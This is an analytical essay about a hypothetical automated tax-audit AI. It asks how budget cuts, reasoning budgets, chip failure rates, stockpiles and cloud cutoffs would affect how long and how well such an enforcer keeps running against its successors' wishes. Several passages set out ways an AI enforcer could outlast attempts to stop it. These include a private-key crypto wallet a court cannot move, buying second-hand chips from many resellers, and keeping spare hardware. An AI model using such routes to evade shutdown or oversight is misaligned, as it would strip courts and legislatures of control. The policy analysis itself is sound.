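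With 2.53 percent of the network's computing power, the group would have needed about a year and a half to produce the 2,015 more blocks required before the puzzle became easier. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that supporters then discussed changing the puzzle, which would make the existing machines useless and let the group recruit new miners. They would still have needed buyers for the resulting coin.

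Neither the machines nor the rule-checking software was enough to change Bitcoin's rules. This suggests that a cloud company could stop the tax-audit AI's audits but would struggle to impose its own rule, because courts would have to uphold the resulting tax bills and taxpayers would have to pay them.

That depends on people noticing, which is much easier with Bitcoin. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check whether a block obeys the rules, but nobody can check as easily whether an AI has judged five million tax returns as the founders intended. Bitcoin's users can also sell their coins if they dislike a change, whereas taxpayers have to pay whoever holds the power to collect.

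### AI agents with money

Since 2025, developers have been building tools for AI agents to earn and spend money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security risks, defines an autonomous financial agent as software built on language models that holds assets, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and plans and carries out transactions without a person approving each one. A tax-audit AI that kept a balance and rented its own chips would fit that definition.

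*The Agent Economy* (2026) is hopeful about agents having their own money. It argues that without it they remain dependent on human sponsors, and it proposes a design in which they rent processors and hire other agents for particular tasks. The payment technology already exists. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, digital coins whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

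The same paper describes the best-known agent with money, Terminal of Truths. Its wallet held a joke coin called GOAT, which the agent promoted until the holding was worth over $1 million. That would pay for about 25,000 of the tax-audit AI's five million audits. The money came from people who found the coin amusing, and selling a large holding at once would probably have lowered the coin's price.

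*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. An agent may act on its own judgment, but whoever administers its servers can still shut them down. A wallet conveniently lets it make payments without a person's approval, but programs could already do that through ordinary banks. Stablecoins don't remove the middleman either. In 2022 the issuer Circle froze coins at addresses the US government had sanctioned.

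Some American states are also moving to prevent AI agents from owning property. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have barred AI from legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* regards these bans as premature. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would forbid any AI system to own or control property, including financial accounts. Read literally, the ban on control could apply to an agent that spends from a wallet its owner set up.

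A bill in the Ohio General Assembly defines the owner of an AI system as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it. Under that definition, the tax-audit AI could have several owners, including the model company, the cloud provider and the tax agency, and they might disagree about its money.

Lawmakers haven't always thought much about AI when writing these bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington State's bill to a dispute over legal rights for a river. The bill's list of things that can't be persons includes AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. The list comes from Utah's law, and South Carolina and Missouri use it too.

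Founders could get around a ban on ownership by putting the money in a trust or company that must spend it on the enforcer. People would run the trust, and a court could replace them or a legislature could change its terms.

An enforcer with its own income is hardest to control if it alone knows the private key to a bitcoin wallet. A court could rule that the coins belong to the tax agency, but it could not move them. It could still order cloud companies and utilities in its own country to refuse the enforcer's payments. The enforcer would still have its money but would need a supplier outside the court's jurisdiction.

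## Do budget cuts change what an enforcer decides, or only how much it does?

An independent income protects the tax-audit AI from budget cuts, which matters more if cuts change its decisions as well as the number of audits. If half the compute simply means half the audits, successors who want to spare their friends have to halve everyone else's audits too. If a cut also changes which taxpayers the system audits, or how often it wrongly accuses them, successors can influence its decisions without attaching a rider to its budget, and perhaps without meaning to.

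### What the Federal Trade Commission chose to enforce

*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), the study behind the theory of legislative dominance, examined what determined which of its many laws the FTC enforced. Weingast and Moran compared the agency's mix of cases with the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those politics with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to legislators' voting records. These scores alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters.

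The estimates cover 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer protection law. It brought a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and under the old rules on labelling fur, wool and textiles.

Only two of the subcommittee's six members after the 1976 election had sat on it before. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, add that the FTC already had many cases under way and couldn't change direction at once.

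The estimates stop just before the turnover, so the sharp change in caseload afterward is a prediction from the earlier pattern. They also relate the caseload to senators' views, not to the size of the FTC's budget, and a subcommittee can influence an agency through hearings, appointments and phone calls. The study is therefore decent evidence that an agency's mix of cases can follow its overseers' views, but weak evidence that the budget is the reason.

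Terry Moe criticized the study in 1987. According to the unsigned student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, he thought the statistical results were spurious and that the study ignored President Nixon, who had appointed two reforming chairmen in a row. They dismissed the FTC's patronage appointees and made it an activist agency, and Congress mostly went along. The objection seems serious, because thirteen years is a short period and it is hard to separate the effects of a president and a subcommittee pushing in the same direction.

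Moe also pointed out that a budget cut is an odd punishment for an agency that enforces too little, because it will then enforce even less. Successors who thought the tax-audit AI was too gentle with shell companies would have to buy it more compute and attach a condition, because halving its compute would not fix the problem.

A budget cut might influence an agency by leaving it unable to afford what it wants to do, or by sending a message that officials heed even when they have the money to ignore it. In *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, Carpenter (1996) tested these explanations against each other, modelling an agency as a hierarchy that has to interpret changes in its budget. He found that presidents and committees influenced agencies through budget shifts that the agencies read as signals, not by limiting total resources. Hierarchy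 slowed the response, which made the budget a less effective tool.

If Carpenter is right, budgets control agencies more through the signal they send than through the money they provide. A tax-audit AI that doesn't care about next year's budget wouldn't respond to that signal. The officials who configure the system would still notice it, and with few layers of management between them and the software, they could act on it within a day.

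### Tax audits since 2010

Between 2010 and 2021, Congress cut the IRS's budget by 23 percent after inflation and its enforcement money by 26 percent, according to Holtzblatt's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee, *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*. Staff fell from about 94,000 to about 80,000. The IRS audited 1 percent of individual tax returns for 2010 and 0.3 percent of those for 2020.

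Enforcement funding fell 26 percent while the audit rate fell 70 percent. Some of the gap comes from fixed costs, which don't shrink with the number of audits. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these make up about 27 percent of the total cost of a large expansion of audits. If the same share applies to cuts, the drop in funding should have reduced audits by about 36 percent, roughly half of what happened. Holtzblatt mentions other causes, including a seven-year hiring freeze, the loss of the most skilled staff, and new duties such as paying out pandemic tax credits.

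Boning and colleagues used the IRS's internal accounts and logs of in-person audits to study which audits the agency gave up when audit rates fell 40 percent between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. Revenue per hour barely changed, whereas it would have risen if managers had dropped the least productive audits first. Audit rates also fell consistently at every income level. IRS guidelines seem to explain both results, because they require auditors to keep a balanced spread of cases across several criteria besides revenue.

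Keeping the balance was expensive. An average audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution cost $5,218 and brought in 96 cents per dollar spent, while one in the top 0.1 percent cost $15,170 and brought in $6.29 per dollar. Audited people also pay more tax for at least 14 years afterwards, and the present value of that extra tax is 3.2 times what the audit itself collects. When these later payments and the lower cost of adding audits to an existing operation are included, an extra dollar spent on audits returns a little over $5 from the bottom half and nearly $13 from people between the 90th and 99th percentiles. It would return $36 from the top 0.1 percent if audits change later behaviour as much there as elsewhere.

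Cutting $1 million from audits of the bottom half would therefore cost the Treasury about $5 million, and cutting it from audits of the top 0.1 percent might cost $36 million. Congress had set only the total budget. An internal rule determined who would escape audit, and it kept the mix of audits steady as their number fell. Founders could write a similar rule into the tax-audit AI to stop successors from using a general budget cut to move audits from one group to another, but the rule would considerably reduce revenue.

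### The cuts of 2025

The next cut was much faster. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS opened 30 percent fewer audits of individuals and 27 percent fewer audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000, so the cut again fell on both groups about equally. Audit revenue, which had risen 41 percent the year before, fell 35 percent.

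A staff shortage doesn't explain all of this. Officials in the small-business division told TIGTA that they had stopped opening audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because they didn't know what resources they would have, according to Taxgirl (2026). That looks more like an effect of Carpenter's signal than of a resource limit.

Broad income groups can also hide changes within them. Accounting Today reported that the IRS lacked the staff to examine more than a tiny fraction of the returns of large partnerships, which are among the most complicated it receives. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* found signs that the staff cuts were increasing the number of "no change" closures, in which an audit ends without altering the tax bill. If so, the cuts are changing decisions in taxpayers' favour as well as reducing the number of audits. A rushed auditor may miss things or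 close a departed colleague's file because nobody has time to finish it.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reported that overall enforcement revenue fell from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, a much smaller drop than in audit revenue. Automated letters made up much of the difference. The IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed a return in fiscal year 2025, and none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. It had paused these notices during the pandemic, so the staff cuts didn't cause the increase. But form letters now account for a larger share of enforcement relative to work by people who look at evidence.

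In 2022 Congress set aside $45.6 billion for IRS enforcement, and the Treasury told the IRS not to raise audit rates above historic levels for people earning less than $400,000. Accounting Today's *IRS high-income taxpayer audits in doubt after layoffs* reports that audits of this group did not increase, although the IRS had yet to define some key terms. Congress has since cancelled 92 percent of the enforcement money, and the rest ran out on 31 December 2025.

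### Fewer auditors and more software

Congress cut the IRS's ordinary enforcement budget by $439 million for fiscal year 2026, and the president proposed cutting another $900 million, or 18 percent, in 2027. The IRS has suggested that technology can make up for the lost staff. Holtzblatt doubts it, because experienced people have to teach the models and check what they produce. The money for the technology is also uncertain. Legislators said the 2022 law would pay for AI that selects audits, but its allocation for modernisation was only $4.8 billion, and the IRS had forecast that it would run out in 2026. TIGTA planned to review how the agency uses new technology in its audits.

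AI selection could end the even spread of cuts that Boning and colleagues found. A model that ranks returns by expected revenue would drop the lowest-ranked ones first, and their figures suggest that these would mostly belong to people with lower incomes. But the result depends on what the model maximises. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of everyone else. In their simulations, choosing returns by total unpaid tax did not produce a higher rate for Black taxpayers. Choosing returns to avoid audits that find no unpaid tax tended to produce a higher rate, as did limiting the share of complex returns. An agency that has lost a third of its auditors has good reasons to do both. So a budget cut could change who gets audited by changing how the model selects returns, even if legislators never discussed that change.

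### Do courts rule differently when money is short?

Courts are a harder test of budget control because judges are well protected from pressure. Eugenia Toma argued in 1991 that Congress uses the US Supreme Court's budget to signal approval or displeasure, and she reported evidence that the justices respond. Her study covers one court with a small budget, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut the justices' pay, so money alone is unlikely to have moved them. Her finding fits Carpenter's view that a budget works as a message.

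Studies of workload provide stronger evidence. Crystal Yang (2016) studied vacant federal judgeships, using judges' deaths and pension eligibility to identify vacancies unrelated to the courts' cases. Prosecutors dropped more cases when judgeships were vacant. The defendants they did prosecute were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison, so the shortage changed both the number of cases and their outcomes. Bert Huang (2011) found a similar effect after a surge of immigration appeals reached two federal appeals courts. Those courts became less likely to overturn lower-court rulings in civil cases unrelated to immigration.

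In both studies, outcomes shifted towards whatever took the least work. A guilty plea avoids a trial, and upholding a ruling usually takes less work than explaining why it was wrong. An overloaded automated enforcer would probably also default to the outcome that takes the least work, and its builders can choose which outcome that is.

The Kansas legislature tried to use the judiciary's budget to influence a single court case. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court held that Kansas's school funding was unconstitutional. The legislature then passed a court-funding bill that took away the Supreme Court's power to choose the chief judges of local courts and gave it to the local judges. One of those chief judges, Larry Solomon, sued in February 2015. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University that helped represent him, the legislature then provided that the judiciary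 would lose its entire budget if a court struck down or even suspended the 2014 change.

A county judge ruled for Solomon that September. This put two years of court funding at risk, so the state's attorney general asked another court to block the funding clause, which it did until 15 March 2016. The Kansas Supreme Court unanimously struck down the 2014 change on 23 December 2015 but did not rule on the clause. Jeff King, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, said, "We were never going to defund the courts" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Kansas Supreme Court strikes down judicial selection law*, 2015). In January 2016 the House voted 119 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 1 to repeal the clause (Associated Press, 2016). The governor signed the repeal on 8 February (Kansas Legislature, *HB 2449*, 2016).

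The judges defied the threat and kept their funding. But the case is weak evidence about ordinary rulings because it concerned the court's own powers, which judges may defend more stubbornly than a stranger's claim to a tax refund. King also left open the possibility of a smaller budget, which is a more believable threat than cutting off all funding.

For an automated enforcer, it matters whether a budget cut takes effect automatically. Most threats to cut a budget need a later vote, which may fail or which legislators may regret. The Kansas cut was automatic, and legislators had to pass a law to stop it. A clause cancelling the tax-audit AI's grant as soon as it audited a farm would work the same way. According to the Kansas attorney general, the state constitution forbade defunding the courts completely, and hardly anyone wanted them to close. An unpopular auditor would have neither protection.

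### The reasoning budget

A human agency has only rough control over how carefully its staff think. Managers can give each auditor more files, but the auditor decides when to stop reading. The operator of an AI system can set its reasoning budget directly, and lowering it may be the easiest way for a funding cut to change verdicts.

Researchers have mostly used test questions to measure how compute affects accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. Its score on a 30-question maths competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two questions. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and a version using 172 times as much compute scored 87.5 percent, making about half as many errors. But Gema and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned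 for longer. When predicting students' grades, some models gave more weight to irrelevant habits with longer reasoning. The same could happen with tax returns, which also contain many irrelevant details.

In the 2026 tests on coding tasks and circuit questions, extra compute made little difference on most problems but a large difference on a few. A smaller reasoning budget would therefore probably leave most of an enforcer's verdicts unchanged but make some of the difficult ones much worse.

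These tests count wrong answers, but in enforcement the direction of the error matters too. Builders could program a system to drop a case if it runs out of compute partway through, and a budget cut would then let more evaders go free. If they programmed it to act on its best guess so far, a cut would also produce more wrongful findings against people who broke no rule.

### One million cases, for illustration

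Suppose an automated enforcer judges one million cases a year and makes a wrongful finding in 2 percent of them, or 20,000. The successors then halve its compute. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the enforcer does | Cases judged | Wrongful findings | Cases nobody examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Judges half the cases with the same care | 500,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
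| Judges every case with half the compute, and the error rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Judges every case, and saves compute only on easy ones | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Spreading the compute thinly gets half a million more cases judged than halving the caseload does, but it also produces 30,000 more wrongful findings. That is one for every 17 extra cases, compared with one in 50 before the cut. Some funders might accept this trade for parking fines, but few would for prison sentences.

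An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 900,000 of the cases are easy, and the enforcer gets 1 percent of them wrong at either budget. The other 100,000 are hard, and their error rate rises from 11 to 31 percent when compute halves. Total errors rise from 20,000 to 40,000, and all the extra errors fall on the hard cases. For a tax enforcer, these might be small businesses with messy but honest accounts.

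The last row of the table shows the best outcome. If the easy cases need only two-fifths of the usual compute, the enforcer can judge all of them with the compute that 360,000 cases used to take. It can give the hard ones the full amount and stay within half the old budget. However, it has to know which cases are hard before it judges them. A return that looks simple because the filer left out a shell company would get the smaller amount of compute, and evaders would learn to file returns that look simple.

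### Who chooses, and who would notice

An ordinary appropriation sets only a total, so the agency official who configures the system chooses which row of the table applies. If the agency rents its model, the supplier may make part of that choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the ChatGPT version included a router that sent each question to either a quick model or a slower one that reasons at length. A tax agency that rented a similar system might not know how much compute went to each taxpayer's case.

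The founders could write a minimum amount of compute per case into the statute and require the enforcer to take fewer cases when money runs short. That rule would protect the accused, but like a cap on chip-hours it would go out of date as software improved. The enforcer would then leave cases unexamined even though it had enough compute to decide them well. A maximum error rate, checked on a sample of cases, would stay suitable for longer.

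Outsiders would notice a fall in the number of cases fairly quickly, because agencies publish how many they handle. The fall in the US audit rate, for example, is a standard complaint in congressional testimony. There is no comparable headline figure for how carefully agencies handle each case, and the taxpayer sees only the final letter. Officials who face a cut therefore have a reason to keep the caseload up and let the quality drop.

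Even the company that runs a model can miss a drop in quality. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers over several weeks. Users had complained, but the company's own tests had not clearly picked up the problem. The bugs had nothing to do with saving compute, but if a developer with full access needed weeks to confirm that its model had got worse, a taxpayers' association would probably need much longer.

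Appeals would provide some warning. If one in ten of the wrongly accused appeals and wins, the example gives 2,000 successful appeals before the cut. Afterwards there would be 1,000 if the enforcer halves its caseload, and 4,000 if it takes half as much care over each case. Anyone who can see the figure could therefore tell which choice the enforcer had made. But appeals take months or years, and many people pay a small bill they don't owe because fighting it costs more. The warning also fails if an AI hears the appeals and the same cut has reduced its reasoning budget.

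### How to find out

Evidence from human agencies is hard to interpret because a legislature that cuts an agency's budget usually also dislikes what the agency does. Officials can respond to the dislike, the lost money or both. Comparing targeted cuts with automatic ones is one way to separate these effects. In 2013 a formula cut the budgets of most American agencies at once, whatever Congress thought of them. If case mixes and outcomes changed after targeted cuts but not after automatic cuts of the same size, officials were responding more to the legislature's disapproval than to the lost money.

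An automated enforcer allows a much cleaner test. An inspector could take 1,000 closed cases and run each of them three times through the system:

1. with the normal reasoning budget;
2. with half of it;
3. with the normal budget, plus a memo saying that legislators have cut next year's grant because they are angry about audits of farms.

A change in verdicts between the first two runs would show the effect of the lost compute. A change between the first and third would show that the system responds to the memo, which one would expect to see in farm cases. The inspector would also need a version of the third run for the officials who configure the system, since the memo might well change their settings even if it doesn't change the model's verdicts.

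Human auditors would also have to work through the same cases to establish the right answers. Boning and colleagues found that an in-person audit of someone with a below-average income costs $5,218, so 1,000 cases would cost about $5 million, or 2.6 percent of the tax-audit AI's computing bill. If the wrongful-finding rate doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the inspector would expect about 20 errors at the normal budget and 40 at half that budget. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred tries. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent would take many times more cases, and the agency would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

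## How long can an enforcer run after its supplies are cut?

Successors may want the tax-audit AI to stop altogether, not just audit less carefully. If it rents its computing, it stops soon after the provider closes the account. If the founders bought its chips, it can run until too many chips have failed. Estimates of the annual failure rate range from under 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

### How often AI chips break for good

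Most of that disagreement comes from which failures people count. A fault that stops a job often clears when someone restarts the software or resets the chip, so an enforcer that can't buy replacements has to worry mainly about permanent failures.

The best counts of permanent failures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its logs. Delta's 448 A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, produced 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of the chips, or about 0.4 percent a year. They replaced two of 608 newer H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8 percent a year.

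These rates are probably too low for an enforcer that uses its chips heavily. Delta's chips were liquid-cooled and busy only about half the time. The count also excludes an earlier testing period, when errors were roughly ten times as frequent and the operators replaced faulty hardware. The H100 estimate rests on only two failures, so the true rate could easily be 2 or 3 percent.

Old chips did about as well in a smaller test. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand V100s, AI chips that Nvidia released in 2018, for a year. They stress-tested the chips beforehand and removed the unsuitable ones. The ordinary processors were the weak point, with five of about 32 failing permanently, along with two network cards and one V100. The paper reports a failure rate of 6.25 percent, which is all eight failures divided by 128, but only 0.8 percent of the V100s failed.

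Newspapers quote a much higher figure. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes an annual failure rate of 9 percent to a Meta study of its Llama model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, and traced 220 of them to a faulty chip or the chip's memory. The 9 percent figure probably comes from counting each of those 220 interruptions as a dead chip and annualizing the rate, but many of the chips may have resumed working.

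The same method gives about 3 percent for a newer training run on 32,000 chips, if each server held eight chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to engineers who fixed specific faults and quickly isolated malfunctioning chips.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, shows that interruptions can be a misleading measure of chip loss. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, a later Nvidia chip. Counting each failure as a lost chip would give an annual loss rate of 22 percent. But ten of the failures came with an error code from the chip, and for all ten the remedy was a reset, a reboot or a restart.

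The share of failures that a simple restart fixes varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7 percent for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent for a study of 256 chips. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset, and others need a new part.

The longest record of chip failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses cleaned data on 19,319 of Titan's chips, of which 4,220 failed at least once in one of two serious ways. That is 22 percent over almost seven years, or roughly 4 percent a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a failure rate of 30 percent a year from the same machine, because Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That average probably covers only the chips that failed. At 30 percent a year, about one chip in eight would have lasted seven years without a failure,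 but almost four in five chips in the cleaned data have no recorded failure.

A yearly loss of 1 to 4 percent therefore seems a fair guess for chips that are well cooled and maintained, but an enforcer that has lost its suppliers may have nobody to maintain them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The monthly figure probably covers whole servers, including many parts besides the AI chips.

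### Survival without replacements

Suppose an enforcer loses a share *a* of its chips every year and nobody replaces them. After *t* years it has (1 − a)^t of them left. If it needs a share *u* of the original fleet to do its work, it lasts until

t = ln(u) / ln(1 − a)

If the founders bought 28,500 chips, the 11,400 that the tax-audit AI needs would be 40 percent of them, so u is 0.4. If 5 percent of the chips are lost each year, enough remain for ln(0.4) / ln(0.95), or about 18 years. At 9 percent, enough remain for about 10 years.

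| Chips lost per year | Basis | Lasts, if it needs 80% of the fleet | Lasts, if it needs 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | H100s in Cui and colleagues | 28 years | 114 years |
| 3% | Chip and memory faults in the 32,000-chip run | 7 years | 30 years |
| 5% | Illustration | 4 years | 18 years |
| 9% | Press figure based on Llama 3 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 22% | IBM's lower figure, 2% a month, with no repairs | 11 months | 4 years |

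The 114-year figure is not credible because the formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in Delta's error rate over time, but they had only two and a half years of data, and nobody has run an AI chip for 30 years.

Spare capacity matters about as much as the failure rate. If an enforcer's founders bought a quarter more chips than it needs and 5 percent of the chips fail each year, it lasts about four years, so the founders' successors could wait it out within a single presidential term.

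### What the formula leaves out

An enforcer that bought all its chips in one order could lose many of them to a single defect. *GATE* notes that some of the chips on Titan failed much earlier than expected and that their 2017 replacements lasted longer. Buying chips from several production runs would reduce the risk of losing many to the same defect.

Cooling is another shared weakness. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke discusses survival curves for Titan, where cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. More than 95 percent of the chips in the lowest cages survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent at the bottom of those cages and just over 60 percent at the top. If a few feet of height made that much difference, a pump failure in a cooling plant without spares could shut down the enforcer well before its chips wore out.

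Network equipment seems to be less of a problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites failure rates from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. In a typical month, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches failed, and 0.051 percent of those switches had a critical error. Both rates come to less than 1 percent a year. But a dead switch can cut off every server connected to it, so the enforcer would want a few spare switches.

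Some of the omissions work in the enforcer's favour. In training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. An enforcer judges tax returns separately, so a dead chip interrupts only the returns it was working on. The operators can also plan for failures to some extent. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* that nobody can reliably predict when a chip will fail, but when they ranked the servers in a large cluster by risk, the riskiest 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of later failures. The tax agency could move its hardest cases off those servers and keep its spare parts for the other servers.

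An enforcer that needs 40 percent of its fleet and loses 5 percent a year lasts about 18 years if its workload stays constant, but only about six if the work grows by 10 percent a year. Better software would let it last longer. With a constant workload and a loss of 9 percent a year, software that did 10 percent more with each chip every year would keep the enforcer going indefinitely. The earlier estimate of software progress, 3.2-fold a year, is far higher than that. But an enforcer cut off from its suppliers would get only the progress that others publish, and might have no one to install it.

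A failing chip can also give wrong answers without stopping. In the 32,000-chip run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some of the searches took days. They noticed the corruption because it disrupted the training, but corrupted verdicts on tax returns might look the same as correct ones. An enforcer without maintenance staff could therefore become less accurate for some time before it stopped, and the people it wrongly accused would be the first to find out about the errors.

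### Old chips and missing vendors

Investors care more about how long a chip stays profitable than about when it breaks. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an analysis by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates. Brightman calculates that an H100 makes $36,000 in its second year but loses over $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. Amazon's chief executive puts the useful life of the company's equipment at five to six years.

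*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts the life of AI chips at one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress. It relies in part on a quote from an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quote to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to come from a service that pays insiders to answer questions. The architect may well know the subject, but the quote is weak evidence compared with Titan's records. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, the French national supercomputer, run their chips hard for five to six years and then use them for several more on lighter jobs.

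The economic limit on a chip's lifespan mostly doesn't apply to an enforcer. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip becomes worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. A tax-audit AI doesn't sell its output, so an audit that brings in thousands of dollars is worth running on a chip that cloud companies would retire.

Obsolescence matters when the enforcer has to keep up with evaders who buy new chips. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats it as a second kind of decay. If chips fail at rate λ and new ones improve at rate g, a fleet's output relative to new hardware shrinks in proportion to e^(−(λ+g)t). For example, if 5 percent of the chips fail each year and new chips get 1.3 times better each year, then after ten years the enforcer would still have 60 percent of its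 chips, but they would do only about 4 percent of the work of a new fleet of the original size. As with a severe budget cut, the people who escaped enforcement would mostly be the very rich.

Vendor support usually ends before the chip fails. In 2025 Nvidia released a version of its programming tools that no longer works with the V100. Old software still runs, so the enforcer could keep using its current models, but new models and security fixes are increasingly built for newer chips. Cao and colleagues ran their cluster without any vendor support. They warn that anyone who does the same has to learn to diagnose and repair the machines or accept having to replace more of them.

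### Stockpiles, second-hand chips and chip factories

The founders' simplest defence is to buy more chips than they need. Cao and colleagues price a second-hand H100 at $18,500, so the 17,100 spare chips in the example would cost about $316 million, or a year and a half of the tax-audit AI's computing budget. Servers and cooling would cost extra.

An enforcer lasts longer if it keeps its spare chips in their boxes. If it runs all 28,500 chips from the start and 5 percent fail each year, it lasts 18 years. If it runs only 11,400 and replaces the 570 that fail each year, the spares last 30 years. This assumes that boxed chips don't age and that someone can still install them decades later.

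An enforcer without a stockpile could buy retired chips such as V100s, which cost about $60 each in bulk in March 2026, down from $10,000 at launch. Thousands of resellers are also harder to police than one manufacturer. The number of chips needed depends heavily on the size of the model. With a small model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 128 V100s did the work of about 3.6 B200s. If the tax-audit AI's 11,400 chips were B200s, about 410,000 V100s could replace them for $25 million. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it would take about 4.5 million V100s, more than all the data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023.

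The old chips would also use about 40 times as much electricity for the same work on the larger model. The tax-audit AI would need roughly 640 megawatts instead of 16, about twice the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1. An enforcer that used old chips to get around an embargo would therefore depend far more on its electricity supplier, and it could not keep its location secret.

Making its own chips would take the enforcer out of the market entirely, but it would need at least:

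- a chip design, and the design software, which comes mostly from three companies;
- a factory, which costs over $20 billion for the most advanced chips;
- lithography machines from ASML, at roughly $200 million or more each for the kind that prints the finest layers;
- high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make nearly all of;
- plants that assemble chip and memory into one package, very pure chemicals, and thousands of experienced engineers.

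One lithography machine would cost the tax-audit AI's entire yearly computing budget, and a chip factory would cost 100 times that. China has spent many years and tens of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry. Its largest chip maker, SMIC, can produce fairly advanced chips on older lithography machines, at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. A tax agency has no prospect of building its own chip industry. A large state might manage it for its security service, most easily if it accepted older chips and higher electricity bills.

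### Microsoft and two of its customers

Companies have cut off cloud services much faster than chips fail. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft began a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. It said that it had relied on its own business records, such as the unit's use of Dutch storage, and hadn't read the customer's files.

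Microsoft's cut took effect immediately, but it came seven weeks after a newspaper report had warned the unit. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said that losing Microsoft's services did no operational damage. The official had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because storage is easy to replace and Microsoft left the military's other contracts in place. The case is decent evidence that a cloud company can end a particular use of its services, but it gives little reason to think that this ends the surveillance.

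The facts of the second case are disputed. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection". Khan apparently did lose the account, but it isn't clear whether Microsoft or the court switched it off.

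The court acted as though it could happen again. Handelsblatt, a German newspaper, reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. Changing office software takes months and requires a replacement. The court had both the time and the replacement because nobody had cut off the whole institution.

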